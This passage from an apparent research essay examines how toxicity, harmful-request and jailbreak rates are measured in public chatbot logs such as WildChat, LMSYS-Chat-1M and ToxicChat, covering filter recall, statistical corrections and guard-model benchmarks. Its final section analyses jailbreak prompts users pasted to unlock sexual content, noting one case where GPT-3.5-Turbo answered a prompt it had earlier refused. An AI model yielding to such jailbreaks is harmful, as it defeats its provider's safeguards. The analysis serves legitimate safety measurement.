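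Whether to remove repeats depends on what the rate is for. Someone planning a moderation system's workload should keep them, because the system has to process every copy, but someone studying how varied harmful requests are should remove them. The shares of flagged content published with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M all include repeats.

### Counting users instead of conversations

Repeats matter most when they come from a few people. Suppose one person has 1,000 flagged conversations and 999 others have one harmless conversation each. Then about half of all conversations are flagged, but only one user in a thousand is responsible.

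WildChat's traffic is less lopsided than that, but still very uneven. Hicke and Tomlinson removed IP addresses that looked like shared networks, meaning those with more than 161 conversations or links to more than three countries, states or languages. That cut 3,099 of the 1.83 million addresses in the filtered version (0.17%) and 21% of the conversations. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which takes prompts from the full version of the first large release, also notes that a small number of users sent many similar prompts. In WildChat-4.8M, one user wrote so much about four video game characters that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* excludes every conversation that mentions them.

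Counting users instead of occurrences can reverse a ranking. In their draft, Zhao and colleagues traced seven well-known jailbreak prompts. The most frequent one appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 IP addresses, while the second most frequent appeared 2,337 times and came from 531.

Researchers commonly count users in two ways, which can give different results. Some report the share of users with at least one flagged message, but heavy users have more chances to be included, just as long conversations do. Others calculate a rate for each user and average those rates, so that everyone counts equally. Hicke and Tomlinson do something similar when they compare groups of users, averaging first within each day and then across the days each person was active.

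Both methods depend on identifying individual users, and IP addresses do this unreliably because one person may appear under several addresses and a whole office may share one. Automated traffic makes this worse. After September 2024, the number of addresses in WildChat-4.8M rose sharply along with the templated conversations, and the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. A script that kept changing its address would produce this pattern, making one operator look like thousands of new users.

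## Human labels and what the filters miss

The rates given so far for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are based only on messages that filters flagged, so they don't show how many toxic messages the filters missed. Finding those requires people to read unflagged messages. Lin and colleagues did this for ToxicChat and found that about 7% of its messages were toxic, whereas using OpenAI's filter alone would have given a rate of about 1%.

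### How people labelled ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues took their definition of toxicity from earlier research on offensive language in social media. It covers offensive, sexist and hateful text as well as some other undesired content. In the trial set of 720 messages, a message counted as toxic if at least three of the four annotators judged it toxic. Fifty-two messages (7.22%) met that threshold.

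The annotators' 96.11% agreement on this set is less impressive than it sounds because toxic messages are rare. Someone who marked every message as non-toxic would have matched the majority nearly 93% of the time. If 96.11% is the share of messages on which all four annotators agreed, they disagreed about 28 messages, more than half the number they labelled toxic, even though they were colleagues using the same definition.

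The researchers wanted a filter that would reduce the number of messages they had to read. They scored the trial messages with Perspective and OpenAI Moderation, then checked how many in each score range were toxic. Neither tool had a cut-off that cleanly separated toxic messages from the rest, but messages with very low scores were nearly always harmless. Allowing for 1% of errors in each range, the researchers could skip reading 61% of the messages with Perspective and 40% with OpenAI Moderation, so they chose Perspective.

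About 437 trial messages scored below the Perspective cut-off, and one of them (0.23%) was toxic. At that rate, the 4,668 messages that the researchers later skipped would include about 11 toxic ones. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single case, and the upper end of the 95% range is about 60. Even 60 more toxic messages would raise ToxicChat's overall rate by only 0.6 percentage points, so the shortcut probably did little harm.

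The final check with GPT-4 covered only messages labelled non-toxic, and the researchers describe no similar check for harmless messages wrongly labelled toxic. The check could therefore only raise the measured toxicity rate, but they don't report how many labels it changed.

### The toxicity rate and the extra batch

After the first batch of 7,599 messages, the researchers labelled another 2,756 by hand and removed material unsuitable for release, which left 10,166. In the paper, they report that 7.10% of these are toxic, or about 722 messages. In an October 2023 blog post, Lin and colleagues give 7.18%, or about 730, and report that people had labelled 5,634 of the messages. Perspective had cleared the others.

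A relabelled version followed in January 2024. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which tests a safety classifier for Taiwanese Mandarin, also uses the test half of this version. It reports that people had labelled 2,853 of the test messages and that 362 of those had a toxicity or jailbreak label. That is 12.7%, but it leaves out the messages that Perspective cleared. With those included, the test half has 5,083 messages, and the share falls to 7.1%. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) puts the unsafe share of the relabelled version at under 7%. The relabelling therefore seems to have barely changed the overall rate, but a researcher who uses only the human-labelled part could report a rate almost twice as high.

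ToxicChat may no longer be a representative sample because of the extra batch of 2,756 messages. Lin and colleagues say they added it to "enrich the test set for evaluation", which could mean making the set larger or adding more toxic messages. But their stated aim was to match the true distribution of toxicity, and they note that the final toxicity rate is close to the 7.22% in the trial.

The extra batch is unlikely to have contained only messages above the Perspective cut-off. About 18% of such messages in the trial were toxic, so the batch would have had about 500 toxic messages, and the rate for the whole dataset would have been about 10% instead of the published 7.1%. A milder skew is harder to rule out, because the trial rate has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. If the true rate in the first batch was 5.3%, at the bottom of that range, the extra batch must have been about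 11.5% toxic to bring the total to 7.1%. The published rate could therefore overstate the toxicity of the demo's traffic in those two weeks by up to two points.

### What the filters caught

Lin and colleagues tested four classifiers on the test half: OpenAI Moderation, Perspective, HateBERT (a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities), and ToxDectRoberta (trained on tweets). The last column of the table shows the share of messages each classifier would flag if 7.1% were toxic, calculated from its precision and recall.

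| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Share it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, cut-off 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 87% |

A researcher relying only on OpenAI's filter would have understated the toxicity rate by a factor of seven, even though most of the flags were correct. Reading a sample of flagged messages is therefore not enough to validate a rate, because it tests only precision, and a filter with high precision can still miss nearly all toxic messages.

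The percentages are consistent with a test half containing 366 toxic messages, of which OpenAI's filter caught 43 and Perspective caught 10. OpenAI's filter also wrongly flagged 8 harmless messages, and Perspective 1. Perspective's 90.9% precision is based on only 11 flagged messages, so it could easily have been quite different in another sample. The low recall figures are much more reliable because they are based on all 366 toxic messages.

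These scores seem to cover the whole test half, including messages that Perspective had cleared, although Lin and colleagues say they used only the part that people had labelled. To catch 77.3% of 366 toxic messages with a precision of 6.3%, HateBERT must have flagged about 4,500 messages, but people had labelled only about 2,800 in that half. If the scores do cover the whole half, the 1.0% for OpenAI's filter is the share of messages it flagged, 51 out of 5,083.

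Lin and colleagues attribute the filters' low recall to their training data, which came from social media. People there mostly post their own views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. One of their examples is a polite request, with a thank-you, for a ranking of races by IQ. It contains no abusive words, but it asks the chatbot for racist content.

To test this explanation, they trained the same small language model on several datasets in turn and measured its performance on ToxicChat. They summarise precision P and recall R in a single score,

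F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. Training on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic online comments, gave an F1 of 28.4%. ConvAbuse, which comes from conversations with earlier chatbots, gave 51.6%. ToxicChat's own training half gave 72.1%, with a recall of 68.7%. A small model can evidently detect most of these messages once it has seen similar ones. The comparison is a little generous to ToxicChat, though, since a model trained on its labels also learns the habits of its annotators.

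### Correcting a rate for missed messages

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this problem, because medical tests also miss cases and raise false alarms. It uses two properties of a test. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that the filter correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share is made up of correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

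Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a filter flags toxic and harmless messages at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the flagged share contains no information about the true share.

On ToxicChat, OpenAI's filter had a sensitivity of 11.7%. It wrongly flagged 8 of about 4,717 harmless messages, so its specificity was 99.83%. With these values, the formula necessarily converts the flagged share of 1.0% back into 7.2%, because the error rates come from the same messages.

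Applying the same error rates to other datasets gives strange results. The formula turns the 3.08% flagged share of user messages in the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample into 25%. It turns WildChat's 6.05% into 51%, which would mean that about half of user messages were toxic. For ShareGPT, where 0.16% were flagged, the estimate is slightly below zero.

One reason is that OpenAI replaced the filter in August 2023 and again in January 2024. *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* (Lin and Wang, 2024) reports that the January version had a precision of 54.8% and a recall of 69.9% on the relabelled ToxicChat. Lin and Wang used a cut-off of 0.02 instead of the filter's own yes-or-no flag, so the improvement in recall is not all due to the new version. At these error rates, the filter would flag about 9% of ToxicChat, compared with 1% in the original test. If the filter's recall on LMSYS-Chat-1M was 50%, the corrected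 share would be 5.8% instead of 25%.

A filter's sensitivity also depends on the mix of toxic messages in a dataset, because it is an average over all of them. A filter that easily spots explicit sex but misses politely worded bigotry will have a higher sensitivity where erotica is more common. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's filter put 88.5% of WildChat's toxic user turns in its sexual category. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% of flagged conversations had a flag in that category.

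A weak filter also makes the correction very sensitive to error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that the bias from borrowing error rates from a different setting grows as the formula's denominator shrinks. With the ToxicChat error rates, the denominator is about 0.115, so an error in the flagged share becomes almost nine times as large. The cautious range for the LMSYS sample, 2.0% to 4.2%, becomes 16% to 35%, even before accounting for uncertainty in the error rates.

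*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for a judge's errors by estimating its sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample with known true labels, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, this would mean having people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. The samples need not be huge. If 6% of 1,000 unflagged messages turned out to be toxic, the margin of error on that share would be about 1.5 percentage points.

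### Messages that an earlier filter passed

Zheng and colleagues hand-picked 110 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M that version 005 of OpenAI's filter had not flagged, to make a difficult test. They call all 110 toxic but also say that the set includes 25 non-toxic messages, so probably only 85 were toxic. They labelled the messages using the filter's five categories, which gave about 20 messages per category, and asked several models to do the same.

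The score was micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories before calculating precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.71. Version 006 of OpenAI's filter, released in August 2023, scored 0.36. This was about the same as the small chatbot Vicuna-7B, which had not been trained for the task. After Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on about 6,000 messages with explanations written by GPT-4, its score rose to 0.65.

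The newer version evidently caught some of what its predecessor had missed, but its F1 score of 0.36 doesn't mean it caught 36% of the toxic messages, since F1 also depends on precision. The test is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's filter compared with GPT-4, because it consists of messages that the filter's previous version got wrong, and a new version is likely to share some of the old weaknesses. The test also can't be used to estimate how common such messages are in the million conversations, because the researchers picked them for being hard.

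### Estimating what two filters both missed

WildChat has no human labels, but it includes the output of two filters, and the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. If few are, the population must be large.

In WildChat, OpenAI's filter caught 46% of the user messages that Detoxify caught. If it also caught 46% of all toxic user messages, the 6.05% that it flagged represents a total of about 13%. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, which *Correspondence*, a comment on a 2014 article in a medical statistics journal, compares with other methods for two overlapping counts:

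total = (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both = (8.12% × 6.05%) / 3.73% = 13.2%.

At least one filter flagged 10.46% of user messages, so on this estimate both filters missed another 2.7%, or roughly 70,000 messages. The same calculation gives 8.1% for the chatbots' replies, compared with 6.58% that at least one filter flagged.

With millions of messages, chance hardly affects these estimates, but the method depends on strong assumptions, including that every flag is correct. In the published WildChat paper, Zhao and colleagues say only that most of the single-filter flags they checked were right. If one in five single-filter flags was wrong and all the shared flags were right, the estimate for user messages would fall from 13.2% to 10.9%.

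The method also assumes that the two filters catch messages independently. If a message that one filter catches is more likely than average to be caught by the other, the estimate will be too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains for overlapping disease registers. This very likely happens in WildChat, because both filters can easily detect a message full of explicit words but have difficulty with a polite request for something vile. In the extreme case, neither filter can detect some toxic messages, so the overlap doesn't reflect them at all.

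*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which applies the method to deaths at work, quotes earlier researchers' warning that there is no direct test for independence, or for the related assumption that every case is equally easy to catch. The review of French databases recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can examine how the sources depend on one another. For WildChat, a third filter would help only if it missed different kinds of cases than the first two, and human readers would be a better choice.

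The overlap implies that OpenAI's filter caught 46% of WildChat's toxic user messages, four times its recall on ToxicChat. The gap is probably due partly to dependence between the filters and partly to WildChat's many explicit sexual messages, which are easier to detect. The 13% estimate is far more believable than the 51% from the borrowed error rates, but it is rough and could be too high or too low.

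### Newer filters on ToxicChat

ToxicChat has become a standard test for guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Researchers usually report a guard model's F1 score on it.

| Filter | F1 on ToxicChat | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (2023 test) | 20.6% | Lin and colleagues |
| OpenAI Moderation (2024 test) | 25.4% | *WildGuard* |
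| GPT-4 | 68.3% | *WildGuard* |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | *WildGuard* |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | 82.2% | Lin and Wang |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.3% | Qwen |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9% | Qwen |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8% | Qwen |
| REALGUARD-8B | 81.2% | Liu and colleagues |

*WildGuard* (2024) already shows a wide gap in scores between OpenAI's filter and large language models. Qwen (2025), the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported the results for Qwen3Guard and for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested both and got nearly identical scores.

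Newer filters do not always score better. Llama Guard 4 does worse than WildGuard, and the best recent models only match ToxicChat-T5-Large, which Lin and Wang trained on ToxicChat in January 2024. REALGUARD's training data also includes the training half of ToxicChat. These high scores may therefore come partly from training on how ToxicChat's annotators labelled borderline messages.

Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on how it treats borderline messages. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and controversial text counts as unsafe in the strict setting and safe in the loose one. On ToxicChat, moving from strict to loose raises the F1 of the largest version from 68.9% to 82.8%. On Aegis, a safety test set from Nvidia, the same change lowers it from 91.4% to 76.0%. ToxicChat's annotators seem to have tolerated borderline messages that Aegis's annotators would have marked as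 harmful, so some of the apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful.

F1 alone doesn't show whether a filter would overstate or understate the toxicity rate, because the score stays the same if precision and recall are swapped. Lin and Wang report 79.8% precision and 84.8% recall for ToxicChat-T5-Large. If 7.1% of messages were toxic, the model would flag about 7.5%, because its false positives and missed toxic messages would nearly cancel out. It would probably give a better estimate for LMSYS-Chat-1M than the old flags do, especially for English messages from the same period, but people would still need to check a sample.

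OpenAI's current filter dates from September 2024. It has new categories for advice on illegal acts, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). On a test set of public data, its scores range from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. The measure combines precision and recall over all cut-offs and has a maximum of 1. Nobody seems to have published the current filter's precision and recall on ToxicChat, and the 11.7% recall from 2023 doesn't show how much this filter misses.

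## Which requests count as harmful

A request counts as harmful when a stated policy forbids the content or help it asks for, so any count of harmful requests depends on the policy. The published rates for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M rely on five categories in OpenAI's filter. Most of the text it flagged was sexual. The filter had no category for weapons, drugs, fraud or hacking, so even if it made no mistakes, it would miss requests that fell only under those topics.

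### Flagged content by category

Zheng and colleagues counted the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations flagged in each category. In the draft of their paper, which covers April to November 2023, Zhao and colleagues give the share of WildChat's user turns flagged in each category.

| Category | LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | Share of flagged conversations | WildChat user turns | Share of flagged user turns |
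|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62.4% | 5.93% | 88.5% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 38.9% | 0.70% | 10.4% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17.5% | 0.79% | 11.8% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 6.6% | 0.14% | 2.1% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Any category | 54,427 | 100% | 6.70% | 100% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a conversation or message can have flags in several categories.

The published WildChat paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of toxic user turns that are sexual. In the text, Zhao and colleagues put it at 88.51%. But their appendix table lists 5.93% of all user turns as sexual, and the paper's overall rate of toxic user turns is 6.05%, which would make the share 98%. The earlier draft has the same 88.51% and 5.93% but an overall rate of 6.70%, and 5.93 divided by 6.70 is 88.51%. The researchers evidently updated the overall rate when they added data up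 to April 2024, but not the breakdown.

The 88.51% figure is therefore correct for the first seven months of WildChat. If the flags on those older messages didn't change, the sexual share in the full release could be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

Vicuna-33B, a larger version of the site's default chatbot, accounts for 3% of all conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M but at least 18% of the sexual ones (6,279 of 33,968). Users may have heard that it wrote good erotica, or a few people may have used it heavily. There is no way to tell because the dataset has no user identifiers.

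### The rate without sexual content

Excluding every LMSYS-Chat-1M conversation with a sexual flag leaves 20,459 flagged conversations, or 2.0% of the million. This removes some conversations that were also violent or hateful. Ignoring the sexual flag instead would keep those conversations. Zheng and colleagues don't say how often the categories overlap, but the count would be at least 21,167, the number flagged for harassment, and at most 35,120, the sum of the four non-sexual categories. That is between 2.1% and 3.5% of the million.

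Dropping harassment as well would leave between 9,499 and 13,953 conversations (roughly 1%) with a flag for violence, hate or self-harm. The rate for the same million conversations can therefore be 5.4%, 2% or 1%, depending on which of the five categories a writer considers harmful.

The effect is larger in WildChat. In the draft's data, only 0.77% of user turns are flagged but not as sexual. Deleting the sexual category would leave between 0.79% and 1.68% of turns flagged.

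WildChat's users look more toxic than those in the LMSYS sample mainly because they asked for more sexual content. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.70% of user turns in the WildChat draft and 3.08% in the LMSYS sample, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. At most 0.77% of WildChat's user turns were flagged without a sexual label, so those flags can explain at most 0.77 points of the gap.

Detoxify flagged 8.56% of WildChat's user turns. According to the draft, its scores passed the 0.1 cut-off for sexual explicitness in 4.81% of turns, for obscenity in 2.95%, for insults in 2.80% and for threats in 0.46%. So 3.75% of turns were flagged, but not for sexual explicitness, which is about five times the figure for OpenAI's filter. Swearing and mild insults probably account for much of the difference, given the low cut-off.

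### Requests outside the filter's categories

The five categories come from a paper by OpenAI staff, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It defines each category by what a text depicts, expresses or supports. The violence category, for instance, covers text that "depicts or shows support for physical violence". None of the categories covers instructions for committing a crime.

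OpenAI added two categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", to its Moderation API on 26 September 2024 (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). The "illicit" category covers advice or instructions on how to commit wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift". The "illicit/violent" category covers the same kind of content when it also involves violence or getting a weapon.

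By then, collection for LMSYS-Chat-1M had been over for a year, and Zhao and colleagues had already published their rates for WildChat. No message in those figures was flagged for asking how to make a weapon or a drug, defraud someone or break into a computer. Some such messages will have been flagged for other content, such as a threat in a question about explosives. A request for a phishing email would normally match none of the filter's categories.

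OpenAI's rules were much broader than its filter. An undated copy of an earlier version of its *Usage policies* forbids malware, fraud and illegal activity in general. The version online in April 2024 bars using its services to develop weapons, distribute illegal substances or violate the security of a system. The filter's flags are therefore a poor measure of how often users broke OpenAI's rules, even in conversations with OpenAI's models.

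WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, so its maintainers could have used the newer filter for at least part of it. If they did, the extra categories may have contributed to the jump in its flagged share. But according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the filter returns the "illicit" label only to users who explicitly request the new model. A 2023 script rerun in 2025 might therefore still have used the old categories.

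The current filter detects sexual content more reliably than the new categories. On OpenAI's test set of public data, it scores 0.95 for sexual content, 0.75 for illicit content and 0.73 for violent illicit content. Even a count that used the full list of categories would probably overrepresent sexual content.

Other filters had longer lists earlier. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a safety classifier from Meta with categories for illegal weapons and controlled substances. The weapons category includes any statement that could help people plan or carry out specific crimes involving guns, explosives, or biological or chemical weapons. This standard is much easier to meet than a requirement that the text show support for violence, and a neutrally worded technical question could meet it.

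Longer lists of harm categories also have gaps. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) points out that HarmBench and AgentHarm, two widely used tests of harmful behaviour, don't treat surveillance as a separate area of harm. OpenAI's current filter has 13 categories, but none for surveillance. It is not obvious what such a category should include, because software that recognises faces across many cameras could be an ordinary engineering project or a way to track dissidents.

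An alternative is to group conversations by topic. Zheng and colleagues describe three of their 20 topic clusters as unsafe. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its chatbot, and also applies that tool to the public datasets LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it found many prompts that tested the models' limits, including a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". WildChat stood out for a large number of harmless requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

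Clustering doesn't need a list of forbidden categories, but it reveals only common kinds of requests. If one in 10,000 messages asked for help with a chemical weapon, clustering would group those messages into a larger cluster about chemistry, where they would go unnoticed.

Such rare requests are hard to count by any method. In prompts sent to OpenAI's models before ChatGPT existed, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about two hateful threats. Measuring how often people ask for dangerous instructions therefore requires either a very large sample or a search for likely cases first, and searching makes the rate harder to work out.

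### Four estimates of sexual content in WildChat

For sexual content, the problem is the opposite. There are several estimates for WildChat, and they range from about 5% to 12%.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Detoxify | User turns with a sexual-explicitness score above 0.1 | 4.81% |
| Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation | User turns with a sexual flag | 5.93% |
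| Washington Post | English conversations seeking sexual content | 7% |
| *Consent in Crisis* | Sexual role-play among recorded interactions | 12% |

The third figure, 7%, comes from a 2024 newspaper analysis. VICE reports that the analysis covered nearly 200,000 English conversations, but Willison writes in *What do people really ask chatbots?* that the journalists categorized a random sample of 458. If the 7% comes from that sample, it represents about 32 conversations, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points.

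The 12% figure for sexual role-play in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of the web data used to train AI models, is well above that range. One would expect it to be lower, since sexual role-play is only one kind of sexual content. The two analyses may have used different versions of WildChat or defined sexual content differently.

It makes sense that both are higher than the filters' figures. In the middle of an erotic story, the user may type only "continue" or "make it longer". Someone who reads the whole conversation will count it as sexual, but a count of user turns will include only the messages with explicit wording.

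### Hard cases

Even with a complete list, people would disagree about individual requests. Erotic fiction about consenting adults matters most because there is so much of it. Markov and colleagues divide sexual content into four levels: content involving minors, acts that could be illegal in real life, legal erotica, and non-erotic material such as sex education. They treat the first three as undesired.

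The filter predicts content involving minors separately but merges the next two levels, so the published totals don't separate love scenes from depictions of rape. Under *Llama Guard*'s definition, which is about encouraging someone to engage in specific sex acts, a love scene may not count.

It is less clear whether a violent scene in a novel counts as harmful. The 2022 definitions allow neutral depictions of violence in context but not extremely graphic ones. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can be wrong for fiction, since they would label "I will kill you" as violence even though it might be unobjectionable in a story. OpenAI's current definition covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which would include most crime novels.

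Counting fiction as harmful could affect many conversations, since Willison reports that creative writing and role-play make up 21% of the Washington Post's sample. The 9,499 LMSYS conversations flagged for violence may include a lot of fiction, and the figure is not a count of people planning to hurt someone.

Few policies would forbid a moderator from pasting in abusive comments and asking the chatbot to classify them. Markov and colleagues also exclude hate speech that someone quotes in order to comment on it from what they count as harmful. But early versions of their filter confidently classified even the phrase "black women" as hateful. Adding 69,000 artificial training examples reduced this kind of error, but a pasted slur is much harder to classify correctly than a neutral phrase.

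A politely worded racist question is a harmful request when judged by what the user is asking for. ToxicChat, for example, includes a request for a ranking of races by IQ. An answer that ranked them would be a derogatory stereotype, which the 2022 definitions count as hateful, and OpenAI's earlier policy also forbade generating hateful content.

The wording of a factual question about a poison may not show whether the request is harmful. A parent, a crime writer and a poisoner could all ask how much of a common medicine is fatal. The five-category filter had no category for such a question unless it mentioned self-harm or violence. The newer "illicit" category covers how to commit illicit acts, so it wouldn't clearly apply either.

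OpenAI's April 2024 policy prohibited using its services to harm oneself or others, but a message may not reveal the user's purpose. An LLM judge's instructions must therefore specify whether to count, for example, any request for information that could help a poisoner, or only requests that state a bad intention. The broader rule will count many innocent requests, while the narrower one will miss malicious users who don't state their purpose.

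### Whether sexual content should count

The main argument for counting sexual requests as harmful is that the provider prohibited them. OpenAI's earlier policy listed "Adult content, adult industries, and dating apps" among forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which gives "inappropriate erotic content" as an example of content that violates the company's usage policies. WildChat ran on OpenAI's models, so a count that includes erotica is relevant to how often users wanted something OpenAI had tried to prevent.

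Some sexual content is much worse than erotica. WildChat-4.8M's maintainers deleted about 1.3% of the original conversations because they were flagged for sexual content involving minors. Some of those flags will be mistakes, but a rate of harmful requests that excludes all sexual content would miss these conversations.

One argument against counting sexual requests as harmful is that most of them are little evidence of danger to other people. A story about consenting adults, for example, has no victim. If nearly nine-tenths of the messages in a headline figure for "toxic" messages are sexual, the figure will badly mislead readers who take it as a measure of dangerous use.

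The prohibition is also ambiguous and could change. *Consent in Crisis* notes that OpenAI's policy at the time restricted sexually explicit content with respect to minors, but that it was unclear whether this covered all sexual role-play. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October of that year, specifically forbid sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. OpenAI has also considered allowing erotica for adults. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan had no launch date after repeated delays and that the restrictions remained. If OpenAI allows erotica, the rate of harmful requests under its policy could fall sharply even if people's requests stay the same.

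The argument from OpenAI's policy hardly applies to LMSYS-Chat-1M, because only 14,882 of its million conversations (1.5%) were with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. Most of the rest were with open models from other developers.

On balance, sexual content is worth counting, but separately from everything else. Three figures, for sexual content involving minors, other sexual content and the remaining categories, would be much more informative than a single rate. They wouldn't require new labels, because both full datasets include the filter's category flags for each message. The third figure still wouldn't measure dangerous requests, because it would mostly consist of harassment and violent text. Counting requests for help with weapons, fraud or hacking would require a new round of labelling with a policy that covers them.

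## What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak prompt, in the usual sense, is a message written to make a chatbot set aside its restrictions. Someone who simply asks for an explicit story may be asking for forbidden content, but isn't trying to trick the chatbot into providing it. Studies of public chat logs often use the word more loosely, and four of them each use different criteria for what counts as a jailbreak.

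| Study | What counts as a jailbreak | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A copy of one of seven known prompts | 9,845 occurrences, or about 0.4% to 1.5% depending on the denominator |
| Lin and colleagues | A message in which annotators saw an attempt to trick the chatbot | 1.75% of first messages |
| Zheng and colleagues | A conversation in which a filter flagged any user message | 2.3% to 22.8% of conversations, depending on the model |
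| Creo and colleagues | A conversation with a toxic user message | 5.0% of conversations |

Zheng and Creo and their colleagues don't require any trick at all, so their rates mostly measure something else.

### Copies of known prompts

Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreak prompts that were circulating on social media, often word for word. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 occurrences of the seven most prominent prompts. Three of the seven, which account for 66% of the occurrences, have names that refer to erotica or "NSFW" material, and the most common one sets up an interactive sexual story. Users therefore seem to have done much of this jailbreaking to get sexual content, which was also the purpose of most of WildChat's flagged messages.

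It is unclear what to divide the 9,845 by. The published paper describes 1,039,785 conversations, which would make the rate 0.95% of conversations or about 0.37% of turns. But its counts are the same as in the earlier draft, which covered 652,139 conversations and 1,646,031 turns. The researchers probably didn't recount, because it is very unlikely that nobody used any of these prompts in the nearly 400,000 conversations added later. With the draft's totals, the rate is 1.51% of conversations or 0.60% of turns.

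Neither version makes clear whether an occurrence is a message or a conversation. If some users pasted the same prompt several times into one chat, the share of conversations would be lower than 1.51%. The share of conversations is the more useful figure because these prompts usually set rules for the rest of the chat. If a user sends one and then writes ten ordinary-looking messages, all eleven turns take place under the jailbreak, but only the first contains the prompt.

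Either way, the count is a minimum for jailbreak prompts in general, because it leaves out every prompt beyond the seven, including any that users wrote themselves. Lists of known prompts also go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreak prompts from 2023 and tested it on prompts from the following nine months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A fixed list of seven texts would probably go out of date faster, since a detector can recognise new prompts that resemble old ones.

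The number of people involved was much smaller than 9,845. The IP addresses for the seven prompts add up to 1,297, or 0.7% of the 191,256 addresses in the draft, and the true number is lower if some people used more than one of the prompts. Some users also sent the same text repeatedly. Kireyev describes a WildChat user who submitted a well-known jailbreak prompt twice in the same month. GPT-3.5-Turbo refused it once and answered it once. Counting occurrences would record two jailbreaks here, even though one person was retrying the same prompt.

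### Tricks that people recognised

Without using a list, ToxicChat's annotators labeled a message as a jailbreak when they thought the user was "deliberately trying to trick the chatbot into generating toxic content" with text that seemed partly harmless. Lin and colleagues report that 1.75% of the 10,166 first messages, or about 178, have this label. Their blog post gives 1.78%, a difference of about three messages.

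Human readers can recognise a trick they have never seen before, so this rule comes closest of the four to the usual meaning of "jailbreak". Its main weakness is that annotators have to guess what the user intended. The rate is also probably somewhat low, because the annotators saw only the first message of each conversation and couldn't catch users who turned to tricks after a refusal. They also skipped messages that Perspective scored as almost certainly harmless. In the trial, this shortcut missed few toxic messages, but it would miss jailbreak prompts that avoid rude words. The later check with GPT-4 may have recovered some of them.

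OpenAI's filter flagged 10.5% of the messages labelled as jailbreaks, and Perspective flagged 1.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test half containing 86 jailbreak messages, of which OpenAI's filter caught nine and Perspective caught one. With so few messages, the margin of error on the 10.5% is about 6.5 percentage points, but even at the upper end, OpenAI's filter missed more than four fifths of the jailbreak messages.

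OpenAI's filter flagged 51 messages in the test half, and only nine of them (18%) were jailbreaks. Counting its flags as jailbreaks would give a rate of 1.0%, not far from the 1.7% that annotators found in the same messages, but the two figures describe almost entirely different messages.

Piet and colleagues used a narrower definition. They split a malicious prompt into an exploit, which is the text that gets round the restrictions, and a payload, which is the harmful request. They studied universal jailbreaks, whose exploits work with many payloads, and excluded tricks built for a single request.

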